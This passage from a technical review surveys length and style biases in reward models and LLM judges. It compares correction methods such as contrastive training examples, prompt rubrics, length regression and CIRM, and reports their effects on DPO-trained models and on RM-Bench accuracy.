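Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, added examples that teach a scorer not to rely on superficial features. For each preference pair, GPT-4o wrote additional wrong answers with a superficial feature such as length, a confident tone or attractive formatting. GPT-4o then checked that the preferred answer was still better, and the researchers discarded the 11.9% of generated examples that failed this check.

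A reward model trained on these data has to score the preferred answer $y^+$ above the ordinary rejected answer and all the attractive wrong ones. If $N$ is the set of rejected answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{s(y^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(y^+)/\tau} + \sum_{y \in N} e^{s(y)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between scores. For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct verdicts that a superficial feature could overturn fell from 33.3% to 12.2%. Most of the improvement came from the new examples, since adding them to an ordinary pairwise loss already reduced the share to 14.4%.

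But the reward model may have learned to penalise the features. Its accuracy was 75.5% on the benchmark's original pairs and 80.5% on the altered ones, which are meant to make the worse answer more attractive. A scorer that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. This may be because the added training answers with attractive features were always wrong. Adding correct answers with the same features would make the features uninformative. The trained model also scored 2.6 points lower on JudgeBench, a general test of judges, although it improved slightly on three other benchmarks.

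### Prompts and rubrics

The easiest change to make to an LLM judge is to its prompt. Soumik measured how often five judges agreed with human preferences on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench. The simple, step-by-step and combined prompts are those from the earlier padding test. The table also shows results for two parts of the combined prompt separately: the rubric, and judging in both orders with conflicts counted as ties. All figures are percentages.

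| Judge | Simple prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

The combined prompt improved three of the judges, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest agreement at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost. The rubric alone changed agreement by two points or less in most cases.

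Some of the combined prompt's gain may come from ties. People declared a tie in 97 of the 400 comparisons. Llama declared 14 ties with the simple prompt and 80 with the combined one.

The results also changed on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%, but the combined prompt reduced Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Ties are always wrong on LLMBar, so turning conflicting verdicts into ties can lower accuracy but not raise it.

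A developer who scores one response at a time cannot swap the order of two answers. The remaining methods, the rubric and step-by-step analysis, did not reliably reduce length bias.

### Changing what the scorer sees

Soumik recommends, but does not test, putting all answers in the same format before judging them. To apply the idea to instruction data, a developer could remove the Markdown from a copy of each response, score the copy, and train on the original. This would keep bold text and bullet points from affecting the score without removing them from the training set.

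Some formatting carries content, however. Removing the line breaks from a Python program can change what it does, and if a user asked for a table, a response stripped of its table would look like a failure. A developer would need to leave code and requested formats intact. Reward models may also be less reliable on stripped text if their training data contained little of it.

To correct for length bias, a developer with several responses to each prompt can limit comparisons to responses of similar length. The developer can also keep the shortest of the responses that score close to the best, an option Huang and colleagues describe in a review of earlier work. A long response is still kept if it scores clearly higher than all the shorter ones.

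Most instruction datasets have only one response per prompt. In that case, a developer can divide the pool into length ranges and keep the best-scored share of each. With ranges of 200 tokens, this method would keep the 200-, 400- and 500-token responses from the invented pool. It would keep the 400-token response, which scored 7.0, but drop the 600-token response, which scored 8.0. Selecting within ranges therefore relies on the same assumption as the regression, that good responses are equally common at every length.

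### Effects on trained models

Huang and colleagues tested whether corrected scores select better training data, since better accuracy on a reward-model benchmark does not show this. They used the corrected rewards for DPO, pairing the best-scored and worst-scored of five answers for each of about 60,000 prompts.

The table compares models trained on raw rewards with models trained on rewards corrected by locally weighted regression. "Win rate" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, and lengths are in characters. The last three columns give the average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction-following, none of which tests open-ended writing. The version of GRM here is different from the one Shinoda and colleagues used.

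| Model and reward model | Win rate, raw | Win rate, corrected | Length, raw | Length, corrected | Benchmarks, before DPO | Benchmarks, raw | Benchmarks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8 | 51.4 | 2,404 | 1,867 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0 | 50.5 | 2,438 | 1,858 | 62.7 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8 | 69.5 | 2,365 | 1,798 | 63.7 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
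| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2 | 70.5 | 2,106 | 1,780 | 63.7 | 55.3 | 58.3 |

The correction made answers 15% to 24% shorter and raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points. The benchmark averages are better evidence than the win rate that the training data improved, because they do not depend on a judge's preferences. DPO lowered these averages in every case, and the correction recovered between a third and two thirds of the drop.

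The simple penalty per character did nearly as well as regression. It recovered slightly more of the loss for Llama with GRM and somewhat less in the other three cases. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reducing the length bias, and only a little from the choice of method.

Shinoda and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIRM and got more mixed results. The table shows results for the models they trained with FsfairX's rewards. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval answers, and GPT-4o scored MT-Bench from 1 to 10.

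| Model | Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2,368 | 7.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1,881 | 7.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | Regression | 43.1 | 47.1 | 1,929 | 7.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | CIRM | 39.5 | 51.2 | 2,345 | 7.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 55.3 | 58.6 | 1,931 | 8.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed penalty | 61.0 | 54.6 | 1,611 | 8.16 |
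| Gemma 2 9B | Regression | 60.6 | 51.3 | 1,522 | 7.96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CIRM | 57.8 | 60.5 | 1,923 | 8.15 |

Regression again shortened the answers and raised the length-controlled win rate, but it lowered the raw win rate and the MT-Bench score. Shinoda and colleagues think regression and the fixed penalty lowered the scores of long answers more than necessary. The judges' own bias toward long answers could also explain the drops in raw win rate and MT-Bench score.

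CIRM raised both win rates by about two points and hardly changed the length. With 805 instructions, differences of this size could easily be noise. CIRM had also barely changed how often FsfairX preferred the longer answer. On TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, CIRM changed the trained models' scores by between −0.3 and +1.0 points across four combinations of model and reward model.

Correcting for one feature can strengthen another. With GRM's rewards, Gemma averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per MT-Bench answer after ordinary DPO, but 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with regression.

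These results are only indirect evidence about selecting data for SFT. Since SFT does not amplify a preference as DPO can, correcting the scores may change an SFT model less. The step-length corrections for maths data did improve models trained with SFT, but they addressed a different bias. A direct test would fine-tune the same base model separately on the examples with the highest raw scores, the examples with the highest corrected scores, and a random sample with the same lengths as the corrected selection. If the last two models did equally well, the benefit of the corrected selection would come from the lengths of its examples, not their scores.

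### Testing for over-correction

A correlation of zero between score and length is poor evidence that a correction worked, because regression produces it whether or not the longer answers were better. A more useful test measures the scorer's accuracy both when length and style agree with quality and when they don't. RM-Bench has an Easy set, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and a Hard set, where the worse answer does. A scorer that ignored style should be about equally accurate on both.

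| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Regression | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

Shinoda and colleagues report that regression almost removed GRM's preference for elaborate answers but reversed FsfairX's. After the correction, FsfairX was 20 points more accurate when the better answer was the plainer one. Its overall accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the change.

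A developer can also build truncation pairs from the data being scored and check that the corrected scorer still gives the complete answers higher scores. Soumik's complete answers are about 300 words (roughly 400 tokens) longer than the truncated ones, so the correction from the invented pool would reduce the complete answer's lead by about 1.6 points. A judge that scores in half-point steps would have to rate the complete answer at least two points higher for it to keep the higher score after correction.

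In one possible case from Soumik's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for padded answers fell slightly with the combined prompt, but the model also chose the complete answer in only 88% of truncation pairs, compared with 100% with the simple prompt. The difference is three pairs out of 25, some of which may be ties caused by conflicting verdicts.

An answer that loses 60% of its text is an easy case, so a scorer could pass this test and still undervalue smaller amounts of useful detail. Removing one necessary step from a proof, or one safety warning from a set of instructions, would be a harder test. The developer can also run the scorer on padded answers, where the extra text should not raise the score. If the scorer starts to rate incomplete answers above complete ones, the developer can reduce the correction.
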